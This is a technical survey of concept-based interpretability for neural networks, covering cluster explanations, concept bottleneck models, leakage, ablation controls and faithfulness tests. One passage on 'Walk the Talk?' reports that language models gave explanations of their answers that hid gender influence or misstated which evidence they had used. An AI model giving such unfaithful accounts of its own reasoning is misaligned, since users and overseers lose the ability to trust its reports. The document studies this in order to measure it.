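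People also found it hard to see how a cluster of sentence pairs related to the prediction. For one contradiction, ChatGPT described what the pairs had in common as "semantic incongruity", which mostly restates the label. Removing the assigned cluster also changed far fewer predictions than in the sentiment task. The researchers suggest that relevant information may be spread over several clusters, and propose using the tree that hierarchical clustering produces instead of a flat list. They had not tested this. They found that clusters became sparse and incoherent when the dataset had fewer than 1,000 examples.

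### Source code

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* applies LACOAT's steps to code models. One task was to identify the programming language of a code snippet. Integrated gradients might select the character "<", which can compare two numbers, delimit a type or open a block of PHP code. If its cluster contains other comparison operators, the model has probably represented it as one too. A cluster of PHP opening tags is more useful than a typical sentiment cluster, because it identifies both the answer and the evidence for it.

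Three annotators judged whether the most important token explained the prediction and whether its cluster helped. The token was enough in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, the token alone was not enough but the cluster helped. Neither explained the prediction in the remaining cases, almost 39%.

The researchers also tried to explain how a model detected code that would not compile, but the attribution scores were unstable. Clusters cannot fix this, because an unstable score may select a different token and therefore a different cluster. Integrated gradients also tends to select punctuation and other syntax. The clusters themselves were moderately stable under edits that left a program's behaviour unchanged. Clusters from before and after these edits overlapped by about 71% on average. Reordering statements reduced the overlap most, to about 53%.

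### Inputs that fit no cluster

LACOAT's probabilities always add up to 1, so one cluster always ranks first, even for an input unlike anything in the training data. A high probability doesn't rule out a poor fit. Suppose representations are single numbers, with one cluster around 1 and another around −1, and the classifier gives the first cluster the probability 1/(1 + exp(−2h)). At h = 1, in the middle of the cluster, the probability is 88%. At h = 5, far from all the training data, it is 99.995%. The probability depends on which side of the boundary a point is on and how far it is from the boundary, not on whether any training examples are nearby.

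Reporting the distance to the cluster's centre would help reveal poor fits, but it can miss some. In VQLC, the codebook method from Yu and colleagues, the encoder rescales each vector, so a representation of unusual length may look normal. VQLC could also report the difference between the original representation and the decoder's reconstruction. A large difference would show that the code leaves out much of the information in that representation.

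Another approach is to report how much of the output the concepts leave unexplained. The language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* splits its final representation into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, and computes its output from their sum. During training, the researchers randomly remove the residual so that the model relies on it less. If the next word's score is 4.0, known concepts might contribute 2.5, unknown concepts 1.0 and the residual 0.5. These contributions are exact, but only because the researchers trained the model with this structure, whereas LACOAT can explain an existing model without changing it.

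## Models that predict through a fixed list of concepts

Concept contributions are also exact in a concept bottleneck model, which scores each concept on a fixed list and computes its answer from those scores alone. The list is therefore part of the model itself.

### Scores, answers and corrections

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify birds. The X-ray models used ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bird models used the same 200 species and 112 attributes that Crabbé and van der Schaar later used. The researchers resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one number per concept, and trained each number to match human labels for its concept.

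Suppose the step from concepts to answer is linear:

severity = 0.5 + 1.2 × (bone spur) + 0.8 × (narrow joint space).

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the severity is 0.5 + 1.08 + 0.16 = 1.74, most of it due to the bone spur. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, they can set its score to 0, and the severity drops to 0.66. A CAV doesn't allow this correction, because it detects a concept in the representation but doesn't control how the network uses it.

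The model has two parts, a concept predictor and a final classifier. In independent training, the final classifier learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a concept predictor that has already finished training. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

task error + λ × concept error,

where a small λ lets the concept scores drift from their labels if that improves the answer. The table gives the errors on new examples. The X-ray column shows the typical error (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 3.

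| Training | X-ray grade | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays but reduced it somewhat on the birds. It improved accuracy when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one type of background for training and then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of these birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50%.

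To simulate corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model had the lowest error, because its final classifier had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, since the final classifier had learned to use the scores as something other than the named concepts.

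### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for the training images, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by starting from a trained network and freezing it. They compute a CAV for each concept from a separate labelled dataset, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The score of concept i for a representation h is

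s_i = (h · w_i) / ‖w_i‖²,

where w_i is the concept's CAV. Only the final classifier, usually a linear one with few nonzero weights, learns from the task's own data.

In classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign, a model using eight concepts scored 0.947, close to the original network's 0.963, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, a model using 170 concepts was only 52% accurate, compared with 70% for the original network. Adding a second classifier that uses the whole representation raised accuracy to 68%, but part of each prediction then bypasses the named concepts.

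A vision-language model can replace the labelled images. CLIP maps images and text into one latent space, so the vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept's direction. Using CLIP raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 52% to 60%, though the list also grew from 170 to 527 concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

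*VLG-CBM* (2024) uses models to produce both the concept list and the labels. A language model proposes visual features for each class, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, searches each training image only for the features of that image's class. If the detector searches for a phrase only in images of one class, any detection identifies that class, even if the phrase is meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) demonstrates this by replacing every concept name with random text. The model could still classify images correctly from one or two of these concepts.

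Other methods use discovered concepts in the bottleneck, as *Concepts from Representations* (2026) does, or add a little human labelling. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), human labels for 340 randomly chosen images were enough to make the concept scores more accurate than those of models that used only vision-language labels.

### Leakage

A concept score is usually soft, meaning it can take any value between 0 and 1, while the concept's label is either 0 or 1. The score can therefore carry information beyond the named concept, which researchers call leakage.

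In a simple example, three species of bird are equally common. Species A has bold stripes, B has faint stripes and C is plain. The only concept is "striped", and the scores are 0.95 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.05 for C. The true concept labels are 1, 1 and 0, so a classifier that receives only the labels has to guess between A and B and is right two-thirds of the time, while one that receives the scores can always be right. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that soft scores add about the answer when the hard concepts are already known. Here, the label provides 0.92 bits about the species and the score provides 1.58 bits, so 0.67 bits leak.

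The extra information also interferes with corrections. A user who sees that a bird of species B is striped might raise its "striped" score from 0.70 to 1. This would correct the score but change the model's answer from B to A.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) reports leakage even when the concepts were unrelated to the answer. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in data with every 4 and 5 removed. Both labels were always 0, so a classifier using them would be right 50% of the time. A classifier using the soft scores was right 69% of the time. A digit's score for "is a 4" depends on how far it lies from the boundary of "4" in latent space, and that distance contains information about what the digit looks like.

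The digit model used sequential training, so leakage can occur even when the task doesn't shape the concept scores. Joint training can increase leakage. In another experiment from the same paper, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two of them. The true labels for those two concepts allowed a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. A jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the missing concept.

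Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes much of the leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy on data with uninformative concepts back to about chance. Some leakage can remain, because many rounded scores together can still describe an input in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they had expected. In *CBM-Bench* (2026), Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues compared several recent designs and found that hard scores leaked less than soft ones but often made the model less accurate.

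A model can have low leakage without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for a design called ECBM, 0.002 compared with 0.052 for a standard bottleneck. ECBM's leakage is so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful because most concept lists are incomplete. In the example with three species, no model restricted to the true label for "striped" could exceed two-thirds accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage to protect accuracy, but also training the model to predict well when the true concepts replace all of its scores, so that corrections still work. The explanation is still incomplete, because a reader of the scores can't tell what the leaked information is. Espinosa Zarlenga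 replies that with an incomplete list, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

### Concept scores that recognise the species

High accuracy on the concepts can also be misleading. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow photo gets the label "black wings", even if the wings are out of view. A model that recognises the species could therefore predict every concept correctly without detecting any of them in the photo.

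Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this bird dataset in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The species-wide labels agreed with what annotators had marked in individual photos only 82% of the time, yet bottleneck models matched the species-wide labels about 95% of the time. The models must therefore have predicted attributes that are typical of a species but that the annotator did not see in the photo. Classifiers that the researchers trained on the annotators' marks alone identified the species in at most 37.5% of photos, while bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because only one person annotated each photo and a picture can show more than yes-or-no labels record. Still, the gap is too large to attribute the models' accuracy to the concepts without further tests.

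Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the extra accuracy by restricting how much of the photo each concept score could depend on. A linear classifier identified 72% of the birds when the scores could depend on the whole photo, 43% when each score came from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Removing unwanted information doesn't explain the whole drop, because very small patches also made the concepts harder to recognise. But even the models with 33-pixel patches often used the wrong evidence. After training on species-wide labels, they mostly predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail from the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species.

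The researchers also blurred the relevant body part in each photo. They did this with a concept embedding model, a type of bottleneck that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Blurring lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

### Why random concepts work so well

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores in post-hoc models measure the named concepts at all. They call the step from representation to concept scores faithful if the scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's own images. In another sense, an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model computed its output. A bottleneck without a bypass is faithful in that sense by design, because the model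 computes its answer from the scores.

A baseline model used random directions in place of the concept directions and trained only the final classifier. Its accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. This held for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird photos.

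A small example shows how this is possible. Let the representation be h = (h₁, h₂), and let the original network compute a class score of 3h₁ − h₂. Choose two arbitrary directions, (1, 1) and (1, 2), and name them "yellow beak" and "long tail". The concept scores are

s₁ = h₁ + h₂ and s₂ = h₁ + 2h₂.

The final classifier can recover the representation from the concept scores s₁ and s₂, since h₁ = 2s₁ − s₂ and h₂ = s₂ − s₁. The original class score, 3h₁ − h₂, therefore equals 7s₁ − 4s₂. For h = (2, 1), the concept scores are 3 and 4, and the class score is 7 × 3 − 4 × 4 = 5, the same as 3 × 2 − 1. An explanation could report that "yellow beak" contributed 21 and "long tail" contributed −16, which add up exactly to the class score even though the names are meaningless.

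The same construction works in larger spaces. If all representations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random directions are almost certainly enough to recover them exactly, however many values each representation contains. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this for networks whose last step is linear. But real representations probably lie near a curved surface. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about when random projections preserve the distances between points. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface but only logarithmically with the number of values in each representation. More curved surfaces need more directions, and recovering the representation may then take a nonlinear classifier.

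A list of several hundred concepts may therefore not be a bottleneck. A model's accuracy is evidence for its concepts only if it clearly exceeds the accuracy of a model that uses an equally long list of meaningless ones. Some papers now include such a baseline. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses random strings and terms from Roman law.

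### When the scores don't match their names

Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the concepts directly on Elements, a set of synthetic images whose true concepts are known. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, as in "red striped square", and there are 36 classes. They had trained the underlying network on images with several objects, but the new task used images with one.

The concept scores were learned from different sources and then passed to two final classifiers. One could learn any relation between scores and classes. The other applied the true rule linking concepts to classes, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. The table gives the results on the task's images.

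| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Freely trained classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
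| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The freely trained classifier was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy did not reveal the differences in the last column. With Grounding DINO's labels, the true rule did little better than chance (about 3%). A user of that model could have checked every step from concept scores to answer, found both the arithmetic and the answer correct, and still been wrong about what the scores measured, because the arithmetic does not show whether a score named "red" detects red.

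Concept accuracy was not a reliable guide either, as Grounding DINO's 85% shows. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model can score well by always answering "absent". If each object shows three of the ten concepts on a list, that model is 70% accurate without having learned anything about the object.

One cause of these failures is covariate shift, a difference between the images used to learn a concept and the images of the task. Scores learned from images that looked different from the task's were 98% accurate on images like those they were learned from, but only 77% accurate on the task. "Striped" meant the same in both sets, but the representations of striped things lay in different parts of latent space, so a boundary that fitted one set did not fit the other.

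The other cause is systematic error in the labels. Suppose the data contain 100 photos of boats on water, 100 of water without boats and 100 of dry land. If a vision-language model labels all 200 water photos "boat", it makes 100 mistakes, and a classifier trained on its labels learns to detect water. A labeller who gets a random third of the photos wrong also makes about 100 mistakes. But if "boat" counts as 1 and "no boat" as 0, the labels average 0.67 for photos with boats and 0.33 for the others, so a classifier trained on enough of this data can still separate them with a cut-off at 0.5.

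Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition on the label errors. For a linear projection trained in the standard way, the learned scores are optimal for the true concept if

average of (given label − true label) × h_j = 0

for every number h_j in the representation. Perfect labels satisfy this, and so do errors unrelated to the representation. In the boat example, let h_j be 1 for photos with water and 0 for the rest. The first labeller's errors give an average of 100/300 = 0.33. The random errors give about 0, because on photos with water as many labels change from 1 to 0 as from 0 to 1. Random errors do pull the scores of real boats towards the middle, so they don't meet the condition for every possible h_j, but classification needs only the boundary to stay in place. This fits the 98% that the true rule achieved when a quarter of the labels were randomly wrong.

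The errors of all three labelling models were correlated with the network's representations, on both the synthetic shapes and the bird photos. Elements was especially hard for Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs and often failed to detect the concepts in plain shapes on a white background. The 4% may therefore not be typical of its labels.

### Estimating the damage without concept labels

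For concepts learned from a separate dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their representations. If it is wrong in a share ε of cases, the estimated divergence between the sets is

d = 2(1 − 2ε).

A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, so d = 0. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, d = 1.8, and the concept images differ greatly from the task's images. A theorem from research on transferring models between datasets limits the concept error on the task to the sum of the error on the concept images, d/2, and terms for sample size and for how well any single rule could fit both sets. With d = 1.8, this limit is at least 90%, which is too high to predict the actual error. The estimate is more useful for comparing possible sources of concept images.

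In the experiments, the correlation between the divergence and the actual loss of concept accuracy from one image set to another was above 0.9 across pairs of the four Elements sets. It was above 0.85 in a comparison of the bird photos with Broden, a general collection of images with concept labels. The experiments cover only these two settings, and Elements is synthetic.

The estimate assumes that a concept means the same in both datasets. If one set of annotators calls a bird "striped" and the other uses the word only for bold bands, the labels could conflict even when the representations match perfectly. When a vision-language model labels the task's own images, the estimate cannot detect the model's errors because there is no second set of images to compare.

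The researchers measure how strongly those errors correlate with the representation. Finding the errors requires the true labels, which users of these methods usually lack. The correlations also ranked the three labelling models in the wrong order. Grounding DINO appeared to be the best choice because it had the lowest average correlation, 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. Under the true rule, Grounding DINO was by far the worst and DINOv3 was the best. The averages are close together and leave out how many errors each model made, which the researchers measure separately.

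Both measures assess the concept scores, not how the final classifier uses them. When Schmalwasser and colleagues learned the concepts from the task's own images with true labels, the scores identified every concept correctly, but the freely trained classifier still used leaked information. Where a true rule links the concepts to the answer, applying it to the scores is the more direct check, because the rule can't use leaked information and gives wrong answers when the scores are wrong. For bird species and arthritis, where the listed concepts don't fully determine the answer, people would have to label the concepts in a sample of the task's own images and compare the scores with those labels.

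## Testing an explanation by removing the concept

Researchers can test a cluster-based explanation by ablation, which means removing the cluster's vector from the representation, running the rest of the network and comparing the new output with the original. Ablation takes the place of changing concept scores, which a user can do in a concept bottleneck model but not in this kind of network. A changed output suggests that the prediction depended on the concept, but the edit may have removed other information too.

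### Subtraction and projection

The cluster's vector v is usually the mean of its training representations. The simplest way to remove it is subtraction:

h′ = h − v.

Projection removes only as much of v as the representation contains:

h′ = h − (h · v / v · v) v.

Suppose h = (2, 3) and v = (4, 0). Subtracting v from h gives (−2, 3), which overshoots because h contained only half of v. Projection subtracts only 8/16 = 0.5 times v and gives (0, 3), which has no component along v. But projection gives the same result for v and −v, so if praise and criticism lie in opposite directions, projecting out one also projects out the other.

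### Results for LACOAT and VQLC

In the 2024 LACOAT paper, Yu and colleagues took RoBERTa's last-layer vector for the token that represents the whole sentence, subtracted the mean of the cluster LACOAT had assigned, and had the classifier predict again. As a control, they repeated this with five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels changed | Labels changed by random vectors |
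|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

The researchers conclude that the cluster's vector is crucial to the model's decisions. In the two-class sentiment task, subtracting the vector changed 42.2% of all reviews from a right label to a wrong one and 1.8% from wrong to right. It therefore changed about 44% of the right predictions and 48% of the wrong ones. This is roughly what would happen if the classifier gave nearly every review the same label after the subtraction, because with two equally common classes about half the labels would change. The published averages can't confirm this.

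In the 2026 VQLC paper, Yu and colleagues used projection instead. They compared VQLC with k-means and LACOAT by measuring how much the removal changed the model's confidence in its prediction. VQLC caused the largest change in 6 of the 9 settings in the main comparison, 5 of them with Llama 2 or Qwen. With BERT included, it caused the largest change in 7 of 12. The table gives VQLC's average change in confidence, with the share of changed labels in brackets.

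| Dataset | RoBERTa | Llama 2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.73 (88%) | 0.03 (35%) | 0.20 (20%) |
| Film reviews | 0.49 (46%) | 0.06 (37%) | 0.09 (8%) |
| Toxic comments | 0.47 (44%) | 0.12 (14%) | 0.17 (16%) |

Some margins were tiny. On news topics with RoBERTa, VQLC scored 0.726, LACOAT 0.722 and k-means 0.718. The difference was much larger with BERT on the same dataset, where VQLC and LACOAT each changed 88% of labels and k-means changed only 34%.

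Llama 2's confidence changed by only 0.01 to 0.12 across the three methods, but its labels changed in 4–37% of cases. A small change in confidence can switch the label when two labels are nearly tied, and such near-ties may have been common because the researchers prompted Llama 2 without training it for the tasks.

A larger effect from removing a concept does not by itself make an explanation more faithful, because removing a vector that contained the entire representation would have a very large effect but explain nothing.

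### Why random vectors are a weak control

A random vector in RoBERTa's 768-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given representation, so subtracting it leaves nearly all of that representation in place. A cluster mean lies close to the representations in its cluster, so subtracting it can remove almost everything, including whatever all reviews have in common. That common part may be large, given the earlier evidence Yu and colleagues cite that representations in higher layers point in similar directions.

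The following example is hypothetical and comes from neither paper. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if

score = h₁ + 2h₂ − 6

is above 0. The first number is about 5 for every review, and the second rises with praise. One review has h = (5, 1), its cluster has the mean (5, 0.9), and the mean of all reviews is (5, 0). A cluster of critical reviews has the mean (5, −0.9).

| Vector subtracted | What remains | Score |
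|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 1 |
| The review's cluster mean, (5, 0.9) | (0, 0.1) | −5.8 |
| Overall mean, (5, 0) | (0, 1) | −4 |
| Mean of the critical cluster, (5, −0.9) | (0, 1.9) | −2.2 |
| The review's cluster mean minus the overall mean, (0, 0.9) | (5, 0.1) | −0.8 |
| Critical cluster's mean minus the overall mean, (0, −0.9) | (5, 1.9) | 2.8 |

Subtracting the review's cluster mean changes the label, but so does subtracting the overall mean, which isn't specific to praise, or even the mean of the critical cluster. Subtracting the review's cluster mean lowers the score from 1 to −5.8. Of that drop, 5 points come from the part that all reviews share and only 1.8 from the praise. Projecting out the full cluster mean has the same problem and also gives a score of about −5.8.

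Subtracting only the difference between the cluster mean and the overall mean (a centred vector) avoids this. The score then falls to −0.8, so the label still changes, but now because of the concept. Subtracting the critical cluster's centred vector raises the score, as it should.

Removing a random vector would not have revealed the problem. Suppose the representation has 766 further numbers that don't affect the score. Removing a random vector as long as the cluster mean would then typically change the score by about 0.4 and make the label negative less than 1% of the time. LACOAT's random vectors also changed fewer than 1% of labels. Its clusters may still have had an effect of their own, but a comparison with random vectors can't separate that effect from the effect of removing what all reviews share. Repeating the test with the means of other clusters and with centred vectors would separate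 the two effects without new clustering.

The zero in the first position is itself a problem, because no real review has such a representation and the classifier never learned to handle one. Tests that delete parts of an input have the same problem. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the resulting drop in performance mixes the importance of the deleted part with the effect of an unfamiliar input. Possible remedies include retraining the model on inputs with parts deleted and filling the gaps with plausible values. A centred vector similarly fills the gap in latent space with a plausible value, since (5, 0.1) looks like the representation of an ordinary, lukewarm review.

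### Removing a different concept

Garg and colleagues used a stricter control for CLVQ-VAE, their codebook method that connects two layers. Besides a random direction, they projected out a code that the method had assigned to other words but not to the sentence's most important word. Removing the assigned code reduced accuracy more than removing this other code in 8 of 9 settings. Both codes would contain any part that all representations share, so this comparison gives better evidence for the specific concept than one with random vectors. However, a code chosen at random may come from a distant part of the space, so removing it may take away less of the representation. A nearby code, such as one that mostly occurs in reviews of the same class, would be a harder test.

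The experiment measured the accuracy of a separately trained classifier, not the language model's own output. For film reviews with RoBERTa, removing the assigned code reduced that accuracy from about 88% to 6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the classifier's two labels would raise its accuracy to 94%, so the edited representations still contained the information about sentiment, in reversed form.

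Projection can cause such a reversal. Suppose positive reviews lie at (5, 1) and negative ones at (5, −1), and the classifier uses the sign of the second number. If the code for a positive review is (5, 1.5), projecting it out of the review leaves about (0.14, −0.46), which the classifier labels negative. By symmetry, projecting (5, −1.5) out of a negative review makes it positive. Because the review and the code share a large first number, projection subtracts almost all of the code, which is enough to flip the sign of the second number. It is not known whether this explains the result for RoBERTa, but accuracy far below chance is a sign that an edit has done more than delete a concept.

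A comparison in Yu and colleagues' VQLC paper also suggests that the effect of removing a concept depends on the method used. They grouped tokens by their most active unit in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of a Qwen model. Projecting out the average representation of the assigned group changed 39% of the predicted news topics, whereas switching off the unit itself changed only 0.6%. The figures were 11% and 1.5% for toxic comments, but 2% and 3% for film reviews. An average representation contains everything the tokens in a group have in common, and the unit accounts for only part of that. Some of the gap probably also arises because an SAE can spread a concept over several units. Switching off the five most active units changed 21% of the news labels and 28% of the toxicity labels.

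### Changing the concept in the input

Researchers can avoid unnatural representations by editing the text or image and running the whole network again. The causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues introduced, is the average difference this makes:

effect = average of f(x with the concept) − average of f(x without the concept),

where everything else about x stays the same. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) contrasts this measure with the sensitivity of CAVs, which it calls correlational. An input that gained the concept need not move in the direction of the CAV.

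Researchers could edit inputs to test some of the explanations that LACOAT suggested. To test the suspicion that RoBERTa associates religion with toxicity, for example, they could replace the religious terms in many harmless sentences with neutral ones and compare the toxicity scores.

The 2022 CEBaB benchmark made this kind of test practical for text. It consists of restaurant reviews that people edited to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. The change in a model's output between the original and edited reviews gives a reference value for the effect of that aspect. CEBaB scores each explanation method by the average distance between its estimates of these effects and the reference values.

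*LIBERTy* (2026) adds a second score, order-faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation ranks the effects of two changes correctly. The two scores can disagree. Suppose that making the food worse lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.30, and making the service worse lowers it by 0.10. One explanation estimates these drops as 0.60 and 0.20, and another as 0.19 and 0.20. The second has the smaller average error, 0.105 compared with 0.20, but wrongly ranks service above food. The first would be more useful to a restaurant owner deciding which to improve first.

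*LIBERTy* also replaces human edits with texts from a known generating process. This process can change one concept while holding all the other random choices fixed, so the reference effects are exact for the model being tested. *TimeSAE* (2026) uses an SAE to approximate the edited inputs for time-series models, and proves that the ranking stays correct if the approximation error is small enough. In the restaurant example, the two effects differ by 0.20, so they stay in the right order as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.10.

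Similar edits can test explanations that language models write for their own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, repeating the question 100 times. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

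They measure the effect of a concept by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers after and before the edit, averaged over the possible edits. KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For the swap it is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The second quantity is how often the explanations cite the concept, which for gender was 0. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between these two quantities across all the concepts in a question. Since each question has only a few concepts and each answer costs money, they estimate the effects jointly for the whole dataset, assuming that related concepts have effects of similar size. On questions about social bias, the explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all left out the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, their explanations were misleading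 about which evidence had affected the answer.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. It edits the visual concepts that a model cites in its explanation, then asks the model again. It edits multiple concepts one after another so that the changes remain compatible. The four models in its main comparison had average consistency scores of 0.52 to 0.57, with overlapping margins of error, so the scores barely distinguish them.

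Editing the input to change one concept may also change a correlated one or make the text less natural. Even a perfect edit shows only that the concept affects the output, not that the effect passes through the cluster in the explanation. Ablating the cluster tests whether it affects the output, but not whether it responds to the named concept in the input.

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, examine that earlier step for photographs of the retina. They hide parts of each photo and record how the scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc change. A reliable score for the optic disc should fall when the disc is hidden and stay almost the same when someone adds a date or logo. They compare scores from an image-segmentation model and a vision-language model. The segmentation model located the concepts better, but the vision-language model's scores for vessels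 responded more faithfully and were more stable under some of the added marks. This audit complements ablation because it measures changes in concept scores, not in a diagnosis.

### Learning concepts that preserve the output

Most methods look for concepts first and test their effect on predictions afterwards. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, instead make the network's predictions part of the search. Their method builds on non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each representation as a sum of concept vectors in varying amounts, with no negative numbers. If the rows of A are the representations of images from one class, the method looks for amounts U and concept vectors W such that UWᵀ is close to A. FACE minimises

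½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(predictions from A ‖ predictions from UWᵀ).

The first term keeps the reconstructed representations close to the originals. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises changes in the probabilities that the network's final layers compute from the reconstructions.

An example shows why the first term is not enough. Suppose a network computes the probability of "rabbit" from the score 40h₂, and an image has h = (3, 0.05). The score is 2 and the probability is 88%. The reconstruction (3, 0) is only 0.05 away, but it lowers the probability to 50%. The reconstruction (2, 0.05) is 20 times farther away and leaves the probability unchanged. Minimising distance alone would select (3, 0), although it loses h₂, the only component the network uses. The KL term is 0.33 for (3, 0) and 0 for (2, 0.05).

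The table compares FACE with ICE and CRAFT, two earlier methods that only minimise distance, on ten ImageNet classes using the image classifier ResNet-34. Lower is better for the first two measures. The deletion score is high if accuracy falls quickly as the most important concepts are removed, and the insertion score is high if accuracy recovers quickly as they are added to a blank representation.

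| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

ICE reconstructed the representations most accurately but preserved the predictions worst. Another test used images of trains that the network had classified correctly. The network's accuracy on these images fell to 40% with CRAFT's reconstructions and stayed at 100% with FACE's.

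The methods can also disagree about the explanation. CRAFT identified the head as the most important concept for "rabbit", while FACE identified the fur. For "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a warning against choosing the more intuitive explanation.

Pinsker's inequality guarantees that if the KL divergence is ε, the absolute changes in the class probabilities add up to at most √(2ε). For ImageNet, ε = 0.220 gives a limit of 0.66 out of a possible 2. For a set of portraits with four classes, FACE reached 0.021, which gives a limit of 0.20. A large λ does not always help, because very high values lowered the deletion and insertion scores on the datasets with many classes.

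The guarantee covers the sum of all 25 concepts that FACE finds for a class, not each concept separately. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with random directions that many sets of vectors can preserve the same output, so individual concepts can be misleading even when their sum is faithful. The deletion scores are stronger evidence about individual concepts, though they depend on how the network handles representations with parts missing. FACE works only with convolutional image networks, and Bhusal and colleagues have not tested whether people understand its concepts.

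### Different tests for different claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because an explanation can support several claims about the model. They sorted eight existing measures by which of three claims each one tests. Their analysis covers explanations made of input features, but the three claims also fit explanations made of concepts.

| Claim | Test for concepts |
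|---|---|
| The prediction depends on the concept | Ablation, concept deletion |
| The concepts are enough to support the prediction | Concept insertion, prediction from a reconstruction |
| The explanation gives the size of each concept's effect | Comparison with measured effects, as in CEBaB |

The proof that the measures can conflict uses a model with four input features and an output score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features.

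| Explanation | Two top features | Score with only those two | Score without those two | Error in predicted effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
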